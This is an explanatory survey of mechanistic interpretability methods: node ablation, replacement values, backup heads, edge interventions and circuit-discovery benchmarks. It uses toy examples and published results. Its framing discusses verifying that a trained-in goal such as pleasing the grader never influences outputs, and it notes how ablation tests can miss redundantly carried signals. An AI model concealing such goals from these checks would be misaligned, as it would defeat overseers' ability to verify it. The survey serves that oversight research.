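# What Interpretability Formalisms Can and Cannot Say About a Model

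## What has to be fixed before a claim about a model can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. One reason people pursue it is to check claims like "this goal never influences the output". A developer might want to check this for a goal that a language model picked up in training, such as pleasing whoever grades it. The model's behaviour is only weak evidence, because a model can behave well for many reasons. So researchers change some of the numbers inside the network during a run and look at the output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey these methods and ask whether this kind of understanding makes models safer.

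Nobody can test the sentence about the goal as it stands. A network contains only numbers, none of them labelled "goal", so a tester has to decide which ones count as the goal, what to replace them with, which prompts to try, what to compare in the output, and how big a difference counts as influence. The word "never" adds another difficulty, because no one can run every prompt. Two careful testers could make these choices differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

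### The network as a graph

The usual first step is to draw the network as a computational graph. Each node in the graph computes a value, each edge carries a value from one node to another, and there are no loops, so everything runs from input to output. The nodes are the network's components. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a small example with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to whatever it received. With x for the input and A for the running total after the first layer:

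A = f₀(x) + x

output = f₁(A) + A

One could merge f₀ with the addition that follows it to get a coarser graph of the same function, or split each layer into its neurons to get a finer one, and nothing in the network determines which graph is correct.

Suppose f₀ doubles its input, and f₁ gives the amount by which A exceeds 5, or zero if A is 5 or less. On the input 1, f₀ gives 2, A is 3, f₁ gives 0 and the output is 3. On the input 3, f₀ gives 6, A is 9, f₁ gives 4 and the output is 13.

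An intervention replaces a value inside the network during a run and leaves the rest to compute as usual. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines the basic kind, a hard intervention, as replacing the function that computes a variable with a constant. The constant often comes from a second run. The reference input is the one whose output the researcher wants to explain, and the counterfactual input is the one that supplies the replacement value. In the example, with 1 as the reference input and 3 as the counterfactual input, replacing only f₁ changes its value from 0 to 4. A stays at 3, and the output rises from 3 to 7. With 1.5 as the counterfactual input, f₁ stays at 0 and the output does not change. A researcher who tries only inputs below about 1.67 will conclude that f₁ does nothing, which is true for those inputs but not for inputs such as 3.

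As Geiger and colleagues point out, a researcher can measure and set every value in a neural network exactly. People who study weather, brains or economies cannot intervene so precisely. The hard part is deciding what a measurement is evidence for.

### The residual stream

Most interpretability work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Two kinds of component work on these vectors. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Each component takes its input from the vector and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream,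 and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After layer ℓ the stream holds

h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h₀ is the vector the model starts from and each other term is what one attention layer or MLP added. The output of an attention layer is itself a sum over its heads.

This makes it easy to target interventions. A head's contribution is a separate term, so a researcher can replace it with another. Because every later component receives a sum, the researcher can also redraw the graph with a direct edge from each component to every later one, then change a term for one receiver while the others still get the original.

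The stream also affects what can count as a component. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it or write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect a meaningful quantity to correspond to one coordinate. It may lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates, or in a subspace, which is a set of such directions. A head often works in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.

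The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step before each component, which fits the additive picture only approximately and for a fixed input. More importantly, the components that receive the sum do not respond in proportion to it. For example, the layer f₁ above does not respond to anything up to 5. Removing two heads together can therefore have a much larger or smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

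### The parts of a testable claim

With the graph in hand, a tester can turn a vague sentence into a definite one by settling six things.

| What to fix | The question | Common choices |
|---|---|---|
| Units | What counts as a component? | Layers, attention heads, neurons, directions in the residual stream |
| Intervention | What does the tester change? | A component's whole output, one edge, one path; at every token or only some |
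| Replacement values | What goes in instead? | Zero, an average, random noise, the value on a counterfactual input |
| Inputs | Which reference and counterfactual inputs does the claim cover? | One sentence template, a benchmark, a sample of ordinary text |
| Measure | What counts as a change in the output? | The score of the right answer, the loss, the distance between whole output distributions |
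| Scope | Must the claim hold for one input, on average, or for all? | Any of the three |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues include most of this in their formal definition of a hypothesis, which consists of a graph, a measure of dissimilarity, a set of important parts, and a distribution from which to draw pairs of reference and counterfactual inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, break the intervention down further for circuits, which are subgraphs that a researcher claims are enough to produce some behaviour. They count six separate choices in how to test a circuit, before the choice of measure. For instance, a tester can overwrite the circuit and see whether the behaviour breaks, or overwrite everything else and see whether it survives. They compared seven well-known earlier works and found that no two had made the same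 choices. Choices that look like details changed the scores a good deal, so a circuit's score depends partly on the method used to test it.

The replacement value is the easiest of these choices to underrate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where [N] is a number. The model followed up with another number 88.1% of the time. That fell to 82.5% when they fed one head a version of the prompt corrupted with noise, but stayed at 88.0% when they fed it the same prompt with a different number. They guess that the head helps register that some number is present, whichever number it is. If so, the head matters for detecting a number but not for identifying which one, and whether "this head is unimportant" is true depends on the replacement value.

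The tester also has to fix how often and how widely to intervene. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) considers tests that swap each variable of an explanation with some probability. At a probability of 0.1, most of the network's state stays the same, while at 0.5 about half of the variables change at once. Asiaee treats these as two different claims, which seems right because an explanation could easily pass at 0.1 and fail at 0.5.

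The researcher must also fix the claim's scope. Under the strictest reading, the output must not change at all for any pair of inputs in the distribution. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that real networks fail this test unless the researcher severely restricts the distribution or labels nearly everything as important. They mostly use the average change, which they call the average unexplained effect, and suggest the maximum for people who worry about rare failures. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose that in the toy network 999 of every 1,000 pairs have both inputs below 1.67, and the remaining pair has 1 as its reference and 3 as its counterfactual. Replacing f₁ then changes the output by 0.004 on average and by 4 at most.

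An average effect also doesn't show what happened on a particular prompt. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that this location is *the* refusal mechanism, or which change would have stopped a given successful jailbreak. They add that words like "circuit" and "feature" refer to different quantities in different papers, which is a good reason to write down the six choices.

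### Stating, testing and proving

The six choices only specify a claim. Researchers test it by drawing some inputs, running the interventions and computing the measure. A proof has to show that the claim holds for every case in its scope, including untested ones.

Sampling works well for estimating averages. Asiaee uses a standard bound under which ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 runs, which is practical. But an accurate average can miss rare cases. If the component matters on one input in a million, a sample of that size will contain no such input about 98% of the time.

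He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general condition for when a finite experiment can settle a claim. It depends on D, the information distance, under the allowed experiments, between the actual network and the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If D is greater than zero, a finite experiment can certify the claim, and on average it needs at least ln(1/α) / D trials, where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. If D is zero, more data does not help. They built two small networks, one with feedback and one without, whose inputs and outputs match exactly at the moment of measurement, so no number of input-output trials could tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 within about 17 trials.

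In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims. The circuit claims among them concern success rates, for example that a small set of heads carries the answer on more than a given share of prompts. A claim that an effect is exactly zero is much harder to certify this way, because even a tiny effect makes it false, and any experiment may give almost the same result for a tiny effect as for none.

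Proof requires other tools, such as software that verifies neural networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) adapts this software to prove that a circuit stays within a set tolerance of the full model for every input in a continuous region, or for every replacement value that inputs in the region can produce. Its experiments are on vision models.

Even a well-run test rests on assumptions that it does not check. A researcher who patches a head and sees the behaviour return usually assumes that the patch did not activate a parallel route that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked in ten interpretability papers for a section stating such assumptions and found none. Two further coders found none in a set of 30. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because Lin and Liu picked the first ten papers by hand and the coders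 worked from titles and abstracts. Whatever the count, a good score shows what changed, but the researcher still has to argue that the change singles out the proposed mechanism.

### More expressive and stricter

Researchers compare formalisms by expressiveness and by strictness, which are easy to confuse. One formalism is more expressive than another if it can represent every hypothesis the other can, and some the other cannot. It is stricter if more of the explanations tested with it fail.

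Moving from nodes to edges lets a researcher state new hypotheses, such as "head A matters only through head B", while every hypothesis about whole heads may pass or fail exactly as it did before. Requiring a match on every input, rather than on average, adds no new hypotheses, but the researcher will reject more of the existing ones.

*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) illustrates the first difference with the distributive law. One model computes x(y + z) and another computes xy + xz. The two give the same output whatever values x, y and z are set to. Their outputs differ only when someone changes the value of x used in one of the products xy and xz but not the other, which an intervention on the whole node x cannot do.

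### Six claims in rising order

The claims people want to make about models differ a great deal in how much they commit the researcher to. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. This attention head makes no difference to the behaviour.
2. Head A feeds head B.
3. Influence runs from the input to the output by one route only.
4. This subspace of the residual stream holds a named quantity, such as the subject of the sentence.
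5. The network runs a given algorithm.
6. This goal never influences the output.

The first three are localization claims, which are about which parts of the network matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state explicitly that localization leaves aside what those parts compute. A localization claim can therefore be right even if every account of what they compute is wrong. In their test, a researcher replaces the parts that supposedly do not matter and expects the output to stay the same. The fourth and fifth are content claims, which are claims that a part of the network carries a particular quantity. To test one, a researcher replaces a part that does matter and uses its supposed meaning to predict how the output will change.

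The sixth claim needs both kinds of evidence. A researcher has to show which part of the network carries the goal, which is a content claim, and then that nothing from that part reaches the output, which is a localization claim. The word "never" extends the localization claim to inputs that nobody has tried.

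## Claims that a component matters, tested by node ablation

The weakest of these claims, that an attention head makes no difference to a behaviour, is also the easiest to test. In node ablation, the researcher overwrites the head's whole output with a value that carries little or no information about the prompt, lets all later layers recompute, and measures how much the model's predictions change. The same method works for a neuron, a layer or a direction in the residual stream. A large change suggests that the component matters for these prompts, but a small change is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

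### Choosing the replacement value

The toy network from the previous section, where f₀ doubles the input and f₁ adds the amount by which the running total A exceeds 5, shows how much depends on the replacement. Suppose the inputs 1 and 3 turn up equally often, so that f₀ normally gives 2 or 6. A researcher could ablate f₀ in four common ways:

| Replacement for f₀ | Value | Output on 1 (normally 3) | Output on 3 (normally 13) | Average squared error |
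|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 3 | 52 |
| Mean | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Resampled from a random input | 2 or 6 | 3 or 9 | 5 or 13 | 25 |
| Best constant | 4.5 | 6 | 10 | 9 |

The component and the inputs stay the same, yet f₀ looks nearly six times as important under zero ablation as under the best constant.

Zero ablation shows what the rest of the network does when the component adds nothing to the residual stream. It needs no data, and it makes sense for units that are usually zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a long list of mostly zero values. Mueller notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that researchers generally don't consider it principled for other units. For those units, zero may be an extreme value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on true statements and 4 on false ones. The neutral value is 3, so setting the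 neuron to 0 gives later layers a stronger "true" signal than any true statement does.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put this on a scale. They take two matched prompts with opposite answers and define the dose of a replacement value v as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the component's two normal activations and Δ is the activation on the other prompt minus the activation on this one. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal of the opposite answer. For the neuron above, zero ablation gives a dose of 3 on a true statement and −3 on a false one. So the researcher who meant to delete the signal has tripled it in one case and more than reversed it in the other.

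Mean ablation keeps the component's average contribution and removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt. With a balanced set of prompts, the mean lies near the neutral value. But the component may never take its average value. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, where no activations lie.

Resample ablation avoids this by replacing the component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. This value is realistic, but it may be inconsistent with what other components computed from the original prompt. Results also vary a lot between draws, so the researcher has to average over many. A more controlled version takes the value from a prompt that differs in one chosen detail, such as a name, to test whether the component uses that detail. It requires matching prompts constructed for each task.

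Researchers can also ablate a component by replacing its value with the one it takes when random noise is added to the input. This tests whether the component depends on the input being intact. The replacement value may still depend on the original prompt, and the noised input may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead ask how well the model could perform without any information from the component. They argue that replacing the component's output deletes information about the prompt, whose effect the researcher wants to measure, but may also do damage by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Their optimal ablation therefore uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss over the task, which they find by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a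 lower average loss, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture cannot be lower than that of its best constant.

One test of optimal ablation used GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model should continue a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median attention head or MLP, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation. The constant used in optimal ablation also carries no information about the prompt, so the extra loss from the other methods must come from spoofing. This is a good reason to prefer optimal ablation for measuring how much information a component supplies.

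Replacing a component's output with a constant removes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt contains a number, both the best constant and the mean can include a signal that a number is present, so a head that supplies only this signal will look useless.

### One pair of heads, two answers

The number experiment from the previous section shows this problem in a real model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran it on each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. The head described there was 5.6 (the digits give the layer and the head's place in it), and head 6.1 behaved in much the same way. For comparison, the intact model produces a number 88.1% of the time:

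| Heads changed | Chance of a numerical completion, values from a noised prompt | Chance of a numerical completion, values from a prompt with another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All 144 | 26.9% | 88.1% |

In the bottom row, where all the heads take their values from a prompt with a different number, the model is as likely as before to produce a number, but its predictions about which number change greatly. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, is 3.108, compared with 2.328 under noise. For head 5.6 alone, it is 0.011.

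The replacement value therefore determined which claim each experiment tested. Swapping in another number tests whether a head matters for which number comes next, and heads 5.6 and 6.1 hardly matter by that test. Using noise also tests whether a head matters for producing a number at all, and both heads make a difference in that test. Some of the drop under noise could be mere disruption, though, because a noised number may not resemble any token in the model's vocabulary.

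### Needed or enough

Ablation can support the claim that a model needs a component, or the claim that a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour. Researchers test the first by removing only that component, and the second by removing everything outside the set and checking that the behaviour survives.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested whether a few heads are enough. They ranked the heads by how much each affected the output and kept only the top few. Two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, recovered 72.8% of the original performance, and eight heads recovered 98.0%. These heads are enough only in combination with the MLPs, which the test left in place.

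A set of components can be enough to produce a behavior without being the full explanation of it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the example of identical voters who decide by majority. With five voters, any three are enough to settle the outcome, and no single voter is necessary. One researcher might report voters 1, 2 and 3 as the mechanism and another voters 3, 4 and 5, and both sets would pass the test perfectly. Something similar happens in a network when several correlated signals feed a function that levels off, because a few of the signals are enough to bring it to its limit.

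Comparing ablation with patching can also mislead. In patching, the researcher replaces a component's value with its value from a prompt with the opposite answer. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two methods measure different quantities in a simple additive model. If a component contributes c to the score on the original prompt and d on the other, deleting it changes the score by −c and patching it changes the score by d − c, so neither change sets a limit on the other.

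For example, suppose three components each contribute −0.5 to a score and a fixed part contributes 0.5. The total is −1, and the model answers "no" because the total is negative. Deleting any one component gives −0.5, so the answer stays "no". Patching in any one component's value from the other prompt, where each contributes 1, gives 0.5, so the answer becomes "yes". Each component therefore looks dispensable to someone who only deletes and decisive to someone who only patches. Khemais derives this without assuming that any part of the network changes its output in response to the damage, though in real language models later parts often do.

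### Backups and compensation

The best-known case is the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's margin, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Removing all three heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensated for most of the loss. The combined contribution of these backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they were held at their usual outputs while the name movers were removed, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

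The same effect occurs in a larger model and on a different task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed a middle attention layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the score of the model's top answer, but lowered it less when that answer had less support. Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, cannot explain the recovery, because this model was trained without it.

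Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) extended the finding to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They compared how much a head added directly to the score of the correct next token with how much that score fell when they removed the head. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, other parts of the network have restored 0.3. They found such repair in many later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

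Part of the repair happens because transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the output. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda measured this on the 2% of tokens where a head adds most to the score of the correct next token. They roughly estimate that the rescaling makes up for about 30% of that direct contribution on average. For one head, the stream shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resampling. They expect the stream to shrink less on tokens where the head contributes little. To limit the rescaling, they suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping the scale factor fixed.

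Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that the network responds to damage at all. They had four models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the effect. Instead of deleting this signal, they turned it down in steps and measured the contributions of later units. A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay flat at first and then jump. But most contributions followed a straight line:

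contribution = own part + γλ

where λ is the dose and γ is a fixed number for each unit. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero. For 52 of them it was negative, which means that the unit contributes more to the right answer as the main signal weakens. On this account, these units are counterweights that always push against the main signal, and ablation merely takes away what they were pushing against.

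The straight line is decent evidence against an emergency switch, at least on this task. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had held out. But they studied only one kind of question, and they chose units whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights is weak evidence about the rest of the network. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This need not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because replacing a neuron's value with its value on a matched statement need not shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

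On both accounts, a small ablation effect may mean either that the head does little or that it does a lot and other components compensate for its removal.

### Causes that single ablations miss

Ablating heads one at a time will also miss the backups. Suppose a main component supplies 1 unit of some signal, a backup supplies whatever is missing, and a third component does nothing. In the intact network, the backup and the idle component both supply 0, and removing either changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an idle component can be identical in every measurement of single components in the intact network, so a better way of scoring those measurements would not help.

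Their remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once with the main components in place and once with them removed, and to rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. On the indirect object task, this ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact network reached 66.5%. Removing the wrong three heads first, even when this did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, so the researcher must already know the main components. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The scores agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

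Because of backups, a good circuit also has to match how the model responds to ablation. A circuit made of the main components can reproduce the intact model's behaviour and still respond quite differently when components are removed. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the full model and the circuit and compared how much the margin fell in each. The two drops differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, by 0.24 when they added their eight top-ranked heads, and by 0.50 when they added eight random heads instead.

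Mueller connects these cases to an old problem in philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Someone who tests the rocks by removing one at a time would conclude that neither broke the bottle. This is overdetermination. It differs from the backup case because both causes are active at once, so there is no main component for the researcher to find and remove first.

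Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown this exact pattern in a large language model. Effects in networks usually add up, so ablating any one of several similar components should have a small effect. But researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which excludes these. If some kinds of information are more likely than others to be carried redundantly, the method will systematically miss those kinds. For the same reason, seeing no change after ablating the activations thought to hold a goal would be weak evidence that the goal has no influence.

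Testing every combination would solve the problem, but GPT-2 small alone has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests also activating a component on prompts where it is normally inactive and checking whether the behaviour appears. This would detect Billy's rock, because it breaks the bottle when thrown alone.

### Where the output goes and what it means

Even a perfect ablation doesn't show how a component has its effect. In the toy network with input 3, setting f₀ to zero lowers the output by 10, from 13 to 3. Of this drop, 6 comes from f₀'s direct contribution to the output and 4 comes through f₁. The ablation gives only the total because it changes f₀'s value for every receiver at once. It would give the same result in a network where the whole drop came from the direct contribution.

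Chaining results together does not establish the routes by which components affect the output. A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output through B. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he did not survive because of the boulder.

Conversely, a component can be important to another component but have little visible effect on the output. Mueller examined how Pythia 70M, a small model, continues numbered lists. A previous circuit for this behaviour contained a "next in the sequence" feature with nothing feeding into it. Mueller found earlier features for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences by measuring effects on that feature instead of on the model's answer.

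Those labels came from inspecting the texts that activate each feature and the predictions that change without it. Ablation alone would not have supplied them, because a large drop in performance after ablating a head is compatible with many accounts of what the head computes. It may supply the answer, affect where a later head attends, or just keep the residual stream at a size that later layers can handle.

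## Claims that one component feeds another, tested by edge interventions

An edge intervention tests whether one component feeds another. It replaces the sender's value for that receiver only, and the rest of the network recomputes as usual. Node ablation can't establish that one component feeds another, because it changes the sender's value for every receiver.

In the toy network, f₀ gives 6 on the reference input 3 and 2 on the counterfactual input 1. A researcher can pass the 2 to f₁, to the final sum that forms the output, or to both:

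| Who gets 2 instead of 6 | f₁ receives | f₁ gives | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Only f₁ | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Only the final sum | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The last row is the same as replacing f₀ as a node. The second tests the claim that f₀ feeds f₁.

In a transformer this is easy to do, because each component reads a sum of earlier outputs. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, give the recipe for an edge from A to B:

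new input to B = old input to B − A(reference) + A(counterfactual)

For the edge from f₀ to f₁, this is 9 − 6 + 2 = 5. The subtraction happens before B's input is rescaled. An attention head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream. The queries and keys determine where it attends, and the values determine what it copies. Li and Janson define an edge by its sender, its receiver and which of the receiver's inputs it supplies, so a researcher can claim that head A affects where head B attends but not what B copies.

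### Why edges say more than nodes

Replacing a node's output with some value v has the same effect as leaving the node alone and putting v on each of its outgoing edges. Every receiver gets v in both cases, and nothing else in the network depends directly on the node's output, so all later values are the same. Any claim about ablating nodes is therefore also a claim about ablating their outgoing edges.

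The converse fails. The two networks from the first section, which compute x(y + z) and xy + xz, give the same output on every input. For example, if x is 2 and y and z are both 1, each gives 4. If we then change x to 3 on one edge into a multiplication and leave any other use of x at 2, the first network gives 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, because it uses x only once, while the second gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5.

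*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* limits this example to cases where the researcher can neither observe nor set the intermediate results. A researcher who could set the product xy to 3 in the second network would also get 5 with only a node intervention. In general, replacing the edge from A to B has the same effect on the output as setting B to whatever it would compute with that one input changed. But B may never take that value on any actual prompt, so zero, mean and resample ablation would find it only by chance. Edge interventions are therefore more expressive than node interventions when the graph is fixed and the replacement values come from the usual ablations.

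The same paper compares two simulated retinas. In the second, 40% of the connections from the light-sensitive cells to the next layer do nothing, and the others are stronger to compensate. Holding a single light-sensitive cell at a fixed voltage produced nearly the same responses in both retinas, with an average distance of 0.044 between them. Setting all the working connections to a common strength raised the distance to 0.131. The experiment used only two random patches of retina, and the theorem behind it is about systems whose wiring the experimenter can't see. A researcher can see the wiring of a neural network, but still has to run the edge intervention to learn its effect.

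Edges can also distinguish behaviours that use the same components. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that circuits for different tasks in Gemma-3-12B overlap much more in their nodes than in their edges. Part of this difference is expected because a graph has far fewer nodes than edges, so even random circuits would share a larger fraction of their nodes than of their edges.

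### Direct and indirect effects

A node intervention measures a component's total effect on the output. An edge intervention on the component's connection to the output measures its direct effect. Its indirect effect is what passes through other components. For f₀ in the table, the total effect is 8, of which 4 is direct and 4 goes through f₁.

The effects along the two routes add up to the total effect only because the output is a sum. Suppose the output is instead the larger of two signals, one straight from A and one that B copies from A. Lowering A from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but setting the signal on just one route to 0 changes nothing, so the separate effects add up to 0 rather than 1.

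Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that whether an effect counts as direct also depends on how the researcher draws the graph. If the graph of the toy network includes a node for the running total A, then f₀ feeds only that node and has no direct effect on the output.

Lieberum and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the score of the correct letter. Their total effects matched their direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. Head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect that was mostly indirect, so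 measuring only direct effects would have understated its importance. It moves information from the text of the correct answer to the last token, where later heads use it to find the right letter.

The term "indirect effect" has another common use, for the effect that changing the *prompt* has through a component. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define two versions for a component M and prompts a and a′, where Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on a when M takes its value from a′:

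natural indirect effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

pure indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

Despite their name, the natural and pure indirect effects are both measured by node interventions, and both include M's direct effect on the output. With inputs 3 and 1, f₀ has a natural indirect effect of 13 − 5 = 8 and a pure indirect effect of 9 − 3 = 6. They differ because f₁ responds only above its threshold.

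Backup heads distort these scores. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the name mover heads had a natural indirect effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then held some later heads at their original values to stop them from compensating. Averaged over many choices of which heads to hold, the scores became 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Holding every later component fixed leaves only the direct effect.

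### Searching for a circuit edge by edge

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its heads and MLPs, too many to test by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time and gives each its value from a counterfactual prompt. If this moves the model's predictions away from the original by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays replaced for the rest of the search:

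D(full model, circuit without the edge) − D(full model, circuit) < τ

where D is the KL divergence. The edges that survive form the circuit. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests edges. In the network whose output is the larger of two equal signals, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because the other is enough, and then keeps the second. The resulting circuit works, but one with only the removed edge would work equally well. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change the result in one experiment, and also found the search very sensitive to the choice of counterfactual prompts.

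ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. It estimates the effect of replacing an edge's value as

(counterfactual value − reference value) × slope of the output measure at the reference value

Two forward runs and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge at once. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

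The estimate can be wrong where the network is nonlinear. In the toy network, with 1 as the reference input and 3 as the counterfactual, replacing the edge from f₀ to f₁ raises f₁'s input from 3 to 7, so f₁ rises from 0 to 2. But attribution patching scores the edge at zero, because f₁ is 0 for all inputs up to 5 and its slope at 3 is therefore zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope between the two input values. Here the slope is 0 for half of that range and 1 for the other half, which gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, the exact answer.

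Plain attribution patching can be quite inaccurate in real models. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Even so, attribution patching recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend using it to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

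*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most of these searches make one decision per edge for all token positions. They can't find, for example, that head A feeds head B only at the subject's name.

### Results on the MIB benchmark

Agreement with hand-made circuits is a poor standard, because those circuits may be wrong. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *MIB*, that tests circuits by what they do. It fixes the prompts and their counterfactuals, asks each method for circuits of many sizes, and replaces everything outside each circuit. Faithfulness is then

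f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the score of the right answer minus the score of the counterfactual one, and "empty" is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does.

The benchmark has two summary scores. CPR is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, so higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. These are some CMD results on the indirect object task:

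| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Edge attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |

The node circuits do badly partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. The result for exact patching on Qwen is more surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, since the method is slow. They also suggest that measuring each edge alone may not predict what happens when many are removed at once, which is the same problem that backups cause for node ablation.

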